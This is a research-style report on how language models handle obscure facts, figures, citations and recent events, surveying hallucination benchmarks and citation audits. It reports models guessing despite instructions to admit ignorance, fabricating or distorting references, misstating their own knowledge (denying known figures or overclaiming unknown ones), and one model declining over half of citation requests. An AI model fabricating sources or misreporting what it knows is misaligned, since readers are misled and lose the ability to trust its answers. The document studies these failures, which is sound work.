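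The launch results are stronger evidence of misplaced confidence. A calibrated model trying to maximise its net score would answer only when it was more than 50% likely to be right, so it should get more than half of its answers right, but 33 of the 36 models did not. Either they overestimated their chances or they guessed despite the instruction to admit ignorance, and we can't tell which from the scores. The models also didn't know the exact penalty, so they couldn't have calculated the 50% threshold.

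### Law, health, business and other fields

No model led in every domain at launch. Jackson and colleagues reported these leaders by net score:

| Domain | Leading model, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Law | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Software engineering | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Humanities and social sciences | Claude 4.1 Opus |
| Business | GPT-5.1 |
| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

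A model can also rank higher in one domain than it does overall. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. For someone choosing a model to answer chemistry questions, the domain ranking is more useful than the overall score.

The domain chart rescales scores within each domain, so these results don't show whether models know more about law than about medicine. Suppose net scores ran from −60 to −10 in law and from −20 to 40 in software. The best model in each domain would get the same colour, even though only the software model was right more often than wrong. The version 1.1 charts use the same scaling, including the one that breaks down software questions by programming language.

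Even unscaled scores would be hard to compare across domains, because the developers selected the questions for difficulty. If models could already answer the easier law questions, the developers would have removed those questions and left harder ones. A low score in law could then reflect this filtering as much as weak legal knowledge.

The kinds of fact also differ by domain. Law is the only domain where Jackson and colleagues specifically allow questions about particular sections of a text, since lawyers need to know which provision applies. Software questions often depend on an exact version number. In one example from the grading guide, the question is which version of NumPy, a Python library, introduced a certain option. The answer is 1.5.0, and "1.5" counts as wrong. One health question is about the number of arteries that cross into the lesser pelvis in adult men, which doesn't change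 from year to year.

Small differences between fields can also be due to chance. If the 3,000 questions were divided equally, each domain would have 500 and each topic about 71. For a model with 60% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for a domain and 11 for a topic. Jackson and colleagues warn against comparing domains on the original 600 public questions, because each domain's sample is even smaller.

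A model could do well on other professional tests and still get the year of a judgment or the size of a dose wrong, because those tests measure different abilities. Stanford HAI reports that models scored between 60% and 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, which involve carrying out tasks rather than recalling isolated facts. Harvey LAB-AA has AI agents prepare legal documents and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, but it checks the work against documents supplied with the task. HealthBench uses physicians' criteria to score a whole conversation about health.

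### Numbers and false precision

A wrong number can be slightly wrong or wildly wrong, which isn't true of most names. In the coal coke example, 28.0 is about 13% above the right figure. An answer of 280 would be more than ten times too high, but both count as one incorrect answer. To show how far off a model's figures are, a researcher would need a measure such as relative error:

relative error = |stated figure − true figure| / |true figure|

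This comes to 0.13 for 28.0 and 10.3 for 280. Which is more dangerous depends on the reader. An engineer would notice that 280 is impossible but might use 28.0 in a calculation.

The number of digits in a figure also implies how exact it is. A reader will take "24.8" to mean a value between 24.75 and 24.85. If a model has learned only that the value is about 25, the last digit is a guess, and the answer doesn't show that. A question that asks for one decimal place encourages this kind of guess. Answering "25" would be more honest, but it would not be marked correct.

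AA-Omniscience barely penalises invented digits. When the right answer is a profit of 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is partly correct under the grading guide because it gives more detail than required. Partly correct answers don't count as hallucinations and, like abstentions, neither raise nor lower the net score, so the model loses only the point it would have earned for a correct answer.

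The guide isn't consistent about near misses, either. It accepts "100.2 million" for a reference answer of 100 million, which has the same kind of unnecessary detail as "28.1 million". It also accepts a height of 1.75 metres when the reference answer is 1.73, although another rule requires numbers to match to the last significant figure. The grader is a language model following these examples, so it could mark similar answers differently. This affects only answers close to the right figure, but many misremembered statistics may be that close.

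LifeEval, the age-at-death test, provides the best evidence about confidence in precise figures. The models' confidence fell much too little as the required precision increased. But LifeEval tests predictions from probabilities, and a model recalling a published figure might behave differently.

### Statistics without a clear source

A statistic is harder to recall than a single number because it also depends on a place, a date and a definition. Suppose someone asks what share of small farms in Kenya use drip irrigation. A model might give a percentage that no survey ever found. It might also give a real percentage from another country or year, or one based on a different definition of a small farm. The answer would look the same in each case.

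People asking for a statistic to support an argument often leave out the year and the definition. The model then has to choose them, and may not disclose that it did. AA-Omniscience isn't designed to detect mistakes in these choices, because its questions must include all the context needed for one exact answer, and the program that writes them removes any that remain ambiguous.

The test also mixes numbers with names, dates and places. Artificial Analysis publishes results by domain, not by type of answer, so its charts don't show whether models are worse at figures than at names. The hallucination rate also covers only short answers to direct questions, which a model can decline to answer. It doesn't show how often a model adds an unrequested statistic to an essay or report.

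Models are probably especially error-prone on statistics about less-documented countries, because they recall facts better when the training text repeats them often. The US unemployment rate appears in thousands of articles, while a small African country's rate may appear in a few tables. WorldBench, a 2024 benchmark, tested 20 models on World Bank statistics such as population and carbon dioxide emissions. Error rates were about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Those models are now old, and newer ones may get more of the figures right.

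AA-Omniscience can't show whether that gap has narrowed. All the questions in its original version were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom. An accuracy of 79% on such questions may overstate a model's accuracy on questions about the laws, companies and public statistics of countries that English-language sources rarely cover.

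## How invented citations arise and how common they are

A reference gives the authors, title, journal or conference, year and usually an identifier. A model can get any of these wrong, as it can with any obscure date or figure. It can also combine plausible authors, a plausible title and a plausible journal into a reference to a paper that does not exist.

### How a plausible reference comes about

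Suppose a user asks for papers on hearing loss among church organists. The model writes each reference from left to right, so the probability of the whole reference is a product:

P(reference) = P(authors) × P(title | authors) × P(venue | authors, title) × P(year | authors, title, venue)

The bar means "given". Each factor measures only how well the next part fits the parts before it. An audiologist who studies musicians is a likely author, "Noise exposure and hearing loss in church organists" is a likely title for that author, and an audiology journal is a likely venue for that title, even if no such paper exists.

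If 20 authors, 50 titles, 10 journals and 15 years are all plausible for a citation, they can be combined into 150,000 references. If only six of those papers exist, a combination picked at random has a 1 in 25,000 chance of being real. A model does far better when a paper appeared many times in its training data, because the real title then makes the real journal and year much more likely than any others. When the model has only weakly memorized the paper, it fills the gaps with details that often appear together. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical result as a mixture of real author names, plausible titles and prestigious venues.

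Models get some parts of a citation wrong much more often than others. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. In 7,581 replies, the model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. Of these, 97% had the right journal and 96% the right year, but only 52% had the right authors. When the authors were wrong, the model had usually named the first one correctly and invented the others. This may be because later papers often cite a work as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears in the training text far more often than the other names.

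Identifiers are even harder to get right, because a title gives little clue to them. The most common is the DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication's web page. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and found 33 nonexistent references that came with a DOI. Twelve of the DOIs led nowhere, but 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a working link doesn't show that a reference is real. A real title can also come with the wrong identifier. One model tested by Topaz and colleagues gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

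### Fabricated, distorted and misattributed citations

A fabricated citation refers to a work that doesn't exist. A distorted citation refers to a real work but gets its title, author, year, venue or identifier wrong. A misattributed citation describes a real work correctly, but the work doesn't support the claim attached to it.

If a real 2009 study found that organists hear as well as other people, a model that cited it with two invented co-authors would be distorting the citation. A model that gave every detail correctly but cited the study as evidence that organists lose their hearing would be misattributing it. Claude 3.5 Haiku distorted a citation when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper by other people.

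Searching for the title is usually enough to expose a fabricated citation. Finding a distorted one requires comparing every field with the database record, and finding a misattributed one requires reading the paper. Topaz and colleagues check the title and the other fields, but not whether the paper supports the passage that cites it.

Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023) examined 636 citations from short papers that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote on 42 topics. According to Linardon and colleagues, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's in that study were fabricated. Among the real citations, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

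### Naser's audit of ten models

Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models, mostly small and mid-sized. The share of references that the study couldn't match to a real work ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The rate also varied by field, from 26.6% for language processing and AI to 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science, and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser suggests that training text contains more AI literature, much of which is free online, than structural engineering literature, which relies on subscription journals. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for recent work. The rate was 74.1% for requests for "recent" advances and 55.0% for requests for "seminal" papers.

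These figures depend heavily on the matching rule. A reference can score up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and it needs 80 to count as real. Suppose a model gets the authors and year right but leaves out the five-word subtitle of a twelve-word title. The title then scores 7/12 of its 60 points, or 35. The total is 75, so the reference counts as invalid, although a reader would find the paper at once. The rule is also lenient about authors, since an exact title and the right year add up to 80 even if every author is wrong.

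Most of the unmatched references were near matches, with 58.3% scoring between 65 and 79 and another 31% between 50 and 64. Only 6% scored below 30, which means they resembled nothing in the databases. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from the 65–79 group and 75 with lower scores. It classified 71 of the first group and 8 of the second as real. Applied to the whole audit, these proportions suggest that about 60% of the "hallucinated" references were real papers, often with distorted details.

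The table shows how the rates change if a score of 65 is enough.

| Model | Invalid below 80 | Invalid below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

With the looser threshold, the models' rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%. These rates are a better estimate of the share of the audit's references that were fabricated, because the stricter threshold also counts distorted and abbreviated references.

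### References chosen from a list

The audit's overall rate of 41.7% is lower than both the 74.1% for recent work and the 55.0% for seminal work, so it must also include other references with a lower rate.

They probably came from prompts described in the paper's appendix. These prompts gave the model a list of papers and told it to choose the five most important. A model can do this by copying, so the task doesn't test whether it can recall references.

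Each model in the study gave 1,515 responses. Of these, 303 were controls without citations and 606 answered requests for references from memory (101 topics, two framings and three repetitions), which leaves 606 responses to the lists. At five papers per response, a model would have copied 3,030 references from the lists.

GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references in total, so by this estimate only about 525 came from memory, fewer than one per request, although the prompt asked for at least eight. If all 406 of its unmatched references were among them, 77% of its references from memory had no match. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5-mini to cite only when it is confident, but then the few references it gave from memory should have been unusually reliable. It may rank first mostly because it gave so few references from memory.

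Across all ten models, about 39,000 references would have come from memory. Even if these included every reference that scored below 65, the invalid-citation rate for recall would be about 31%. That is well above 17.4% but well below the rates for recent and seminal work, which are based on the stricter threshold.

The control condition in Naser's audit can't show whether models add citations without being asked, because its prompt told them not to cite specific papers or authors. Naser reports that no model gave a formal citation in 3,030 control responses and concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, but this result shows only that the models followed the instruction.

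### The GhostCite benchmark

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, without giving them a list to copy from, and obtained 331,809 usable ones. They counted a reference as valid if its title was at least 90% similar to that of a real work, even if the authors, venue or year were wrong. The researchers then checked by hand 400 references that the software had classified as valid and 400 that it had classified as invalid. They agreed with it on all of the valid ones and 392 of the invalid ones.

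About half of the references (50.3%) were invalid, and the models differed enormously.

| Model | Invalid-citation rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.84% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.84% |
| GPT-5 | 50.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.47% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 79.98% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.93% |

The rate also varied by field. Averaged over the models, it was 28.8% for computation and language and 80.2% for digital libraries. Even DeepSeek's rate ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in the category for miscellaneous computer science. In artificial intelligence, all of Grok's references were invalid, and most of them combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt.

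Newer references were much less likely to be real. The invalid-citation rate was 27.61% for references dated 2000 and 98.75% for those dated 2025. One possible cause is that the models' training data included fewer recent papers. Another is that the models, which generated the dates themselves, tend to put recent dates on papers they invent. The models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so most work published in 2025 was too new to be in their training data.

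### Why GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini look so different

Although GPT-5 is the larger model, its invalid-citation rate in one study is more than four times GPT-5-mini's rate in the other. The lists probably explain much of this difference, since most of GPT-5-mini's references seem to have come from them. Xu and colleagues also gave GPT-5 less opportunity to abstain by requiring an exact number of references and ruling out an empty answer.

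GPT-5's 50.9% is also an average of two rates, 42.5% without search and 59.0% with options for web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The researchers reached the models through an outside service and warn that these options may not have activated OpenAI's own search tools. The 42.5% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with a test of memory.

There is no simple way to convert rates between GhostCite and Naser's audit. DeepSeek-V3.1 invented a smaller share of its citations in GhostCite (14.2%) than in Naser's audit (28.9%), while Llama 4 Maverick invented a larger share (45.8% against 33.5%). The studies used different fields, prompts and matching rules, so comparing a rate from one with a rate from the other can't show which of two models is more reliable.

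### Familiar and obscure subjects

Differences between academic fields in the rate of invented citations may reflect the fields' journals and databases as much as the model's knowledge of them. Linardon and colleagues studied only mental health. In June 2025 they had GPT-4o write a general and a specialised literature review on each of three disorders, then searched by hand for all 176 references.

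| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 6% | 64% |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 28% | 60% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 29% | 29% |

Depression is by far the most studied of the three disorders, and GPT-4o rarely invented references about it. It is also the one most readers know best, so someone who first tries a chatbot on depression may then trust the chatbot too much on the other two.

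Narrower requests did not always produce a higher rate of fabricated references. For binge eating disorder, 46% of the references in the specialised review were fabricated, compared with 17% in the general one. For body dysmorphic disorder, the figures were 24% and 32%. Each review was a single reply, so chance variation between replies could explain a good part of these differences.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, set an easier task. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a real paper's title and authors (only the first author if there were more than two) and asked for the paper's entry in BibTeX, a format for storing references. All three models could search the web, and they did so for 97% of the entries.

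The 931 papers included highly cited, rarely cited and recent papers. Most of the recent ones came out after the models' stated cutoffs. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. This table shows the share of entries in which each field was correct.

| Field | Highly cited | Rarely cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
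| Title | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Venue | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| All nine fields tested | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Search should in principle work as well for an obscure paper as for a famous one, so the decline suggests that the models still relied partly on memory, although new papers are also harder to find online. The author figures are also lenient, because an answer needed only the first author's surname to count as correct. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, accuracy across all the papers fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

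Few of these errors were inventions. The models made up 1.8% of the fields and left out 10.1%, and most of the rest were partly correct. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 895 had only one or two faulty fields. In 14 entries, at least three fields came from a different paper or version. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time.

Distorted citations like these are easier to repair than fabricated ones, because a correct record exists. Rao and Callison-Burch looked up each paper in bibliographic databases and had the models revise their entries to match. The share of entries with no errors rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

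### Why real references recur

When a user repeats a request for citations, a model tends to give the same real papers again but different invented ones. A well-known paper appears many times in the training text with the same title and authors, so the model gives that combination a high probability. An invented paper is one of thousands of combinations that would fit about equally well, so any particular one is unlikely to recur.

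Suppose a model includes a particular real paper in 60% of its replies and a particular invented one in 1%. Over three replies, the chance that the real paper appears at least twice is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%, compared with about 0.03% for the invented one. Different models also tend to cite the same real papers, because they were trained on much of the same literature, but they have no common source for invented ones.

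Naser measured both effects. The percentages show how many references matched a real work.

| Where the reference appeared | Matched a real work |
|---|---|
| In one model's answers only | 16.5% |
| In two models' answers | 87.4% |
| In three or more models' answers | 95.6% |
| In one of three runs of the same model | 28.6% |
| In two or three runs of the same model | 88.9% |

The lists may also have inflated these results. If models choose from the same list of real papers, they will often agree, and the papers they agree on will be real.

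GhostCite supports the pattern without that problem. Xu and colleagues calculated a stability score, which is one minus the number of different titles divided by the total number of references. A score of 0 means that no title recurs. GPT-5 scored 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones. The titles that recurred most were those of famous papers, such as "U-Net" in computer vision. Topaz and colleagues included 50 passages that had originally been published with a fabricated reference. The models almost never reproduced that reference, and when they invented one, it was usually new.

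A reference is more likely to be real if a model gives it again when asked a second time, but many references that aren't repeated are also real. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once with low reasoning effort and once with high. Their counts imply that about 89% of the low-effort references that recurred in the high-effort list matched a real paper. About 72% of those that didn't recur also did, so keeping only the repeated references would discard thousands of real ones.

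A model might also consistently repeat a false reference that has spread through the papers it was trained on. Xu and colleagues found 16 published papers that cite a real study under the same wrong title, which apparently came from a website's "cite" button.

### Asking a model to check references

A user might instead ask a chatbot whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues gave their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half valid and half invalid, and asked whether each was valid. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, and GPT-5 36% of the time. The most accurate, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting almost everything. It rejected all 50 invalid references but accepted only 6 of the 50 valid ones.

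Random guessing would be right about half the time, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a score of 38%. The references may have been unusually misleading. They came from the study of published papers, in which people checked by hand the references that the software had failed to match. The invalid ones had been convincing enough to get through peer review, and the valid ones, if they were among those checked by hand, were real works that are hard to find. The test is good evidence against relying on a chatbot's verdict alone, but it doesn't show that models do worse than chance on ordinary references.

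Models do better when they can search properly and read what they find. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents on legal citations. All but the weakest found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases, but none could reliably detect wrong page references, often because the page numbers are available only in commercial databases. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the misquotations and misrepresented content, and weaker models found about half. Misrepresented content is the legal equivalent of a misattributed citation, which a title search can't detect.

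The wording of a reference can also help indicate whether it is invented. In Naser's audit, "et al." appeared in 22% of matched references and 5% of unmatched ones. A program that used only such features separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88, or 0.83 for models that weren't in its training data. Some of that success may come from recognising references that the models had copied from the lists.

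### Models released in 2026

Newer models invent fewer references, but how many fewer depends on the task. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, released between 2023 and 2026, without web search. Overall, 55.4% of replies named a paper that the researchers couldn't find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The lowest rate was 10.2%, for Claude Opus 4.8, and the highest was 98.4%, for the very small Ministral 3B.

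Finding a real paper and describing it correctly turned out to be separate abilities.

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, of those | Every field right, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

An audit that checked only whether the cited papers exist would score these three models the same. But a user who copied Sonnet's references into a manuscript would have to correct far more of them than with the other two models.

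In this test, the model had to find a paper to fit one particular sentence, which is harder than giving references on a broad topic, where it can choose the papers it knows best. Most of the sentences also came from passages where an earlier author had cited something that doesn't exist, so some may have no suitable source. These difficulties may partly explain why DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the lowest invalid-citation rate in GhostCite, gave a real paper with a working identifier in only 45.4% of its replies here.

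GPT-5.5 did well on the broader task that Mobini and colleagues set, also without search. With low reasoning effort, 78.3% of its references matched a real paper, 9.4% were possible matches and 12.4% had no match. With high effort, 84.8% matched and 6.8% had no match. More reasoning helped in every field, by 1.8 to 12 points.

Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked models for references from 2020 or later on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries and disorders. They switched off search and told the models not to fabricate. DeepSeek-V3 still invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. Each model gave only 100 references, but the results fit the larger studies, in which models invent references more often for recent work and for narrow subjects.

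A more optimistic report, Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more"), describes a Stanford University study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. The study found that the newest models hardly ever cite nonexistent works. This needn't contradict the audits, because a model that can search, decline or choose a familiar topic will invent far fewer references than one that has to fill a particular gap from memory. The audits also don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or the Gemini 4 models, which do much better than their predecessors on other specific facts.

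### Signs of doubt in the answers

None of these audits asked the models to state their confidence, but a few recorded behaviour that may reflect it. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, on the grounds that it couldn't supply reliable bibliographic details. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9%, and every other model declined fewer than 3%. Opus's low fabrication rate is largely due to these refusals. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined. However, the two models answered different sets of questions, and Opus's may have been harder if it declined inconsistently.

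Seifi and Seyfi found that 54.1% of fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 14.1% of fully accurate ones. They interpret this as partial calibration in GPT-5.3 and Grok-4. DeepSeek-V3 showed no such sign, since all eight of its fabricated references had an identifier. A missing identifier is a reason to check a reference, but nearly half of the fabricated references included an identifier.

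The summaries that reasoning models give of their own thinking are less useful. Mobini and colleagues had a model rate how much caution each of GPT-5.5's summaries expressed, from 1 to 5. High reasoning effort produced more caution and more real references. But at a given level of effort, references that followed a cautious summary were no more likely to be real than those that followed a summary with no caution. The same was true when the summary described checking whether the papers existed. GPT-5.5 had no search tool or database in this test, so it could only check the references against the same memory that had produced them.

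## Events near or after the end of the training data

Models invent references to recent work more often than to older work, and they have similar trouble with recent events. A model's effective cutoff is the date after which its measured knowledge of events falls to chance. This date is often earlier than the cutoff its developer publishes, and it can differ between kinds of facts.

### Why knowledge thins out before the cutoff

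Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" in a slightly different sense, to mean the month whose text a model predicts best. They tested models on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, predicted the mid-2019 versions best.

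Old copies in the training data explain the gap. A 2023 web crawl still picks up versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. When a fact changed in 2022, the training data therefore still contained many copies of the older one.

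Models also recall fewer events from just before the cutoff, because their training data covers those events thinly. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts drawn from GPT-4.1, whose stated cutoff is June 2024. The collection included 232 deaths dated to 2024, and the monthly number dropped below 20 by June. People die at a fairly steady rate, so the decline reflects the model's training data.

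The same thing happens with software. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on successive versions of programming libraries. Scores on functions that had changed between versions fell by 4.8 points across the releases before a model's cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it. Scores on unchanged functions were flat. *LibEvoBench* attributes the decline to how much code using each version existed by the time of training.

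### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as when an actor died. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and the researchers used a statistical method to look for dates when a model's scores suddenly dropped. They also asked each model for its cutoff. The last column gives the share of questions about events after the final drop that each model declined.

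| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

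Only GPT-4o gave its knowledge cutoff correctly. The others gave dates nine months to almost three years too early, so asking a chatbot for its cutoff is unreliable.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops in one model may correspond to separate stages of training. That may be right for some models, but models from nine companies show a drop in February 2023, which points to a shared cause, such as a change in the web text that all the companies collect, or harder questions from that month on.

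The models also differed widely on events after their cutoffs. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly every question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, declined only 32% and had an average score of 0.19. At most 19% of its replies can have earned any credit, so at least 49% were wrong answers, despite the instruction not to speculate.

Many of the questions included a date, such as one about the victim of a shooting in New York on 4 December 2024. A date makes it easier to recognise that a question is about something after the cutoff, but people often leave it out, so models may decline to answer less often in ordinary use. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a factory worker's blood lead level required action, the model relied on outdated US standards. It didn't mention that this level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, or suggest that its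 information might be old.

### FinDendro: knowing and claiming to know

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared models' actual knowledge with their reported knowledge. Financial researchers often test a model's forecasts on past data, which is pointless if the model can recall the outcomes. The team built a benchmark, FinDendro, from 2,226 US facts dated between 1999 and 2026. It covers monthly economic figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

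For each fact, a model first chose among several possible values. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. Many figures hardly change from month to month, so a model could often be right by repeating the previous one. Qian and colleagues therefore left out the 47% of numerical facts that could be answered this way. They also weighted the Federal Reserve's decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would score only a third. On the remaining 1,340 facts, guessing scores about 27%.

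GPT-5 correctly answered 76% of a subset of 1,340 of these facts, but claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226. The paper's other results imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340.

Accuracy also includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.27, so k = (accuracy − 0.27) / 0.73

The table uses this formula to estimate how much each model knew, and gives its claims on the same 1,340 facts.

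| Model | Correct | Estimated share known | Claimed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 52% |

GPT-5 claimed to know too few facts, and Llama claimed to know more than twice as many as it seems to have known. DeepSeek and GPT-4o claimed to know about the right number in total, but DeepSeek often claimed to know the wrong ones. It was right on 65% of the facts it claimed to know and 48% of those it said it didn't, compared with 83% and 34% for GPT-4o.

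The formula is only approximate, because a model may have partial information about a price and rule out some of the options. Some of GPT-5's denials were certainly false. Within the period its knowledge covered, which ended in the third quarter of 2024, it denied knowing 46% of the facts but still got 75% of those right. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a guess.

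GPT-5 denied knowing any of the 231 facts dated after that period, and its accuracy on them fell to 33%. It therefore showed no sign of overclaiming about events after its cutoff on dated questions with an option to admit ignorance. By contrast, two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of all the facts, although their accuracy was only 36–37%.

Whether a model overstated or understated its knowledge also depended on the kind of fact. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5% of them, while Llama got 32% of the economic figures right and claimed to know 53%. For Federal Reserve decisions, the claims of all four of the larger models were much closer to their accuracy.

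Llama also claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023, although its accuracy fell to about chance for events after mid-2021, seven quarters earlier. Meta's stated cutoff for the model is December 2023. With a looser threshold for where knowledge and claims end, the gap was still six to seven quarters.

Llama's knowledge of some subjects extends past mid-2021. On the news questions that Pęzik and colleagues asked, the same model did well on events up to February 2023 and had some knowledge of events up to September of that year. Its claims to know financial figures therefore ended around the time its knowledge of the news began to weaken. These claims may have depended on whether the period was familiar rather than on whether Llama could recall the figure.

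FinDendro's mix of questions also changed in January 2021. Federal Reserve decisions made up 25% of the facts before then and 6% afterwards. Llama did worse on economic figures than on the other facts combined, so a larger share of them could have lowered its score in 2021 even if its knowledge hadn't changed.

These results suggest that models aren't overconfident about everything specific or recent. A model can deny knowing a figure that it can recall, or recognise a period and claim to know figures that it can't recall. Neither result measures overconfidence directly, because the models made a yes-or-no choice about whether they knew a figure and didn't give a probability. GPT-5 might have been 70% sure of a share price and still have chosen "I do not know", especially since the prompt told it to choose that answer if it didn't know.

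Qian and colleagues also told the models to answer as if it were the last day of the month before each event. GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. The instruction changed how the models described their answers but did not remove the outcomes they remembered.

### Which year a model takes it to be

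A model also needs some idea of today's date to recognise that a question may be about something after its cutoff. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested for this by asking the model for the current year. They also gave it phrases such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether it continued with a past-tense verb or with "is", "are" or "will". They took the year implied by the model's grammar to be the first one for which the present or future tense was more likely than the past.

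In 13 models without post-training, the year implied by the model's grammar was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. Such models therefore write as if the end of their training data were the present, however long ago that was.

Developers often add the date to the system prompt, which contains instructions the user doesn't see. One study tested this on a small model, OLMo2-1B, after training it with a line giving the year. When the researchers changed the year in that line, the model stated it correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but the year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time. Larger models did better on verbs, though not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B stated every target year correctly, and its verbs matched 53% of them.

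In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested factual answers rather than verb tense, using an administrative reform in Vietnam. On 1 July 2025, the country went from 63 provinces to 34 and abolished all its districts, which changed thousands of addresses. Hòa Hiệp commune, for instance, was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province and is now in Ho Chi Minh City.

At least 20 of 67 models knew about the reform, in that they usually named the new province when the question mentioned the reform. But when the researchers asked which province an old address was in without mentioning the reform, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Most of their wrong answers gave the old province without indicating that anything had changed. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised six models to 100%.

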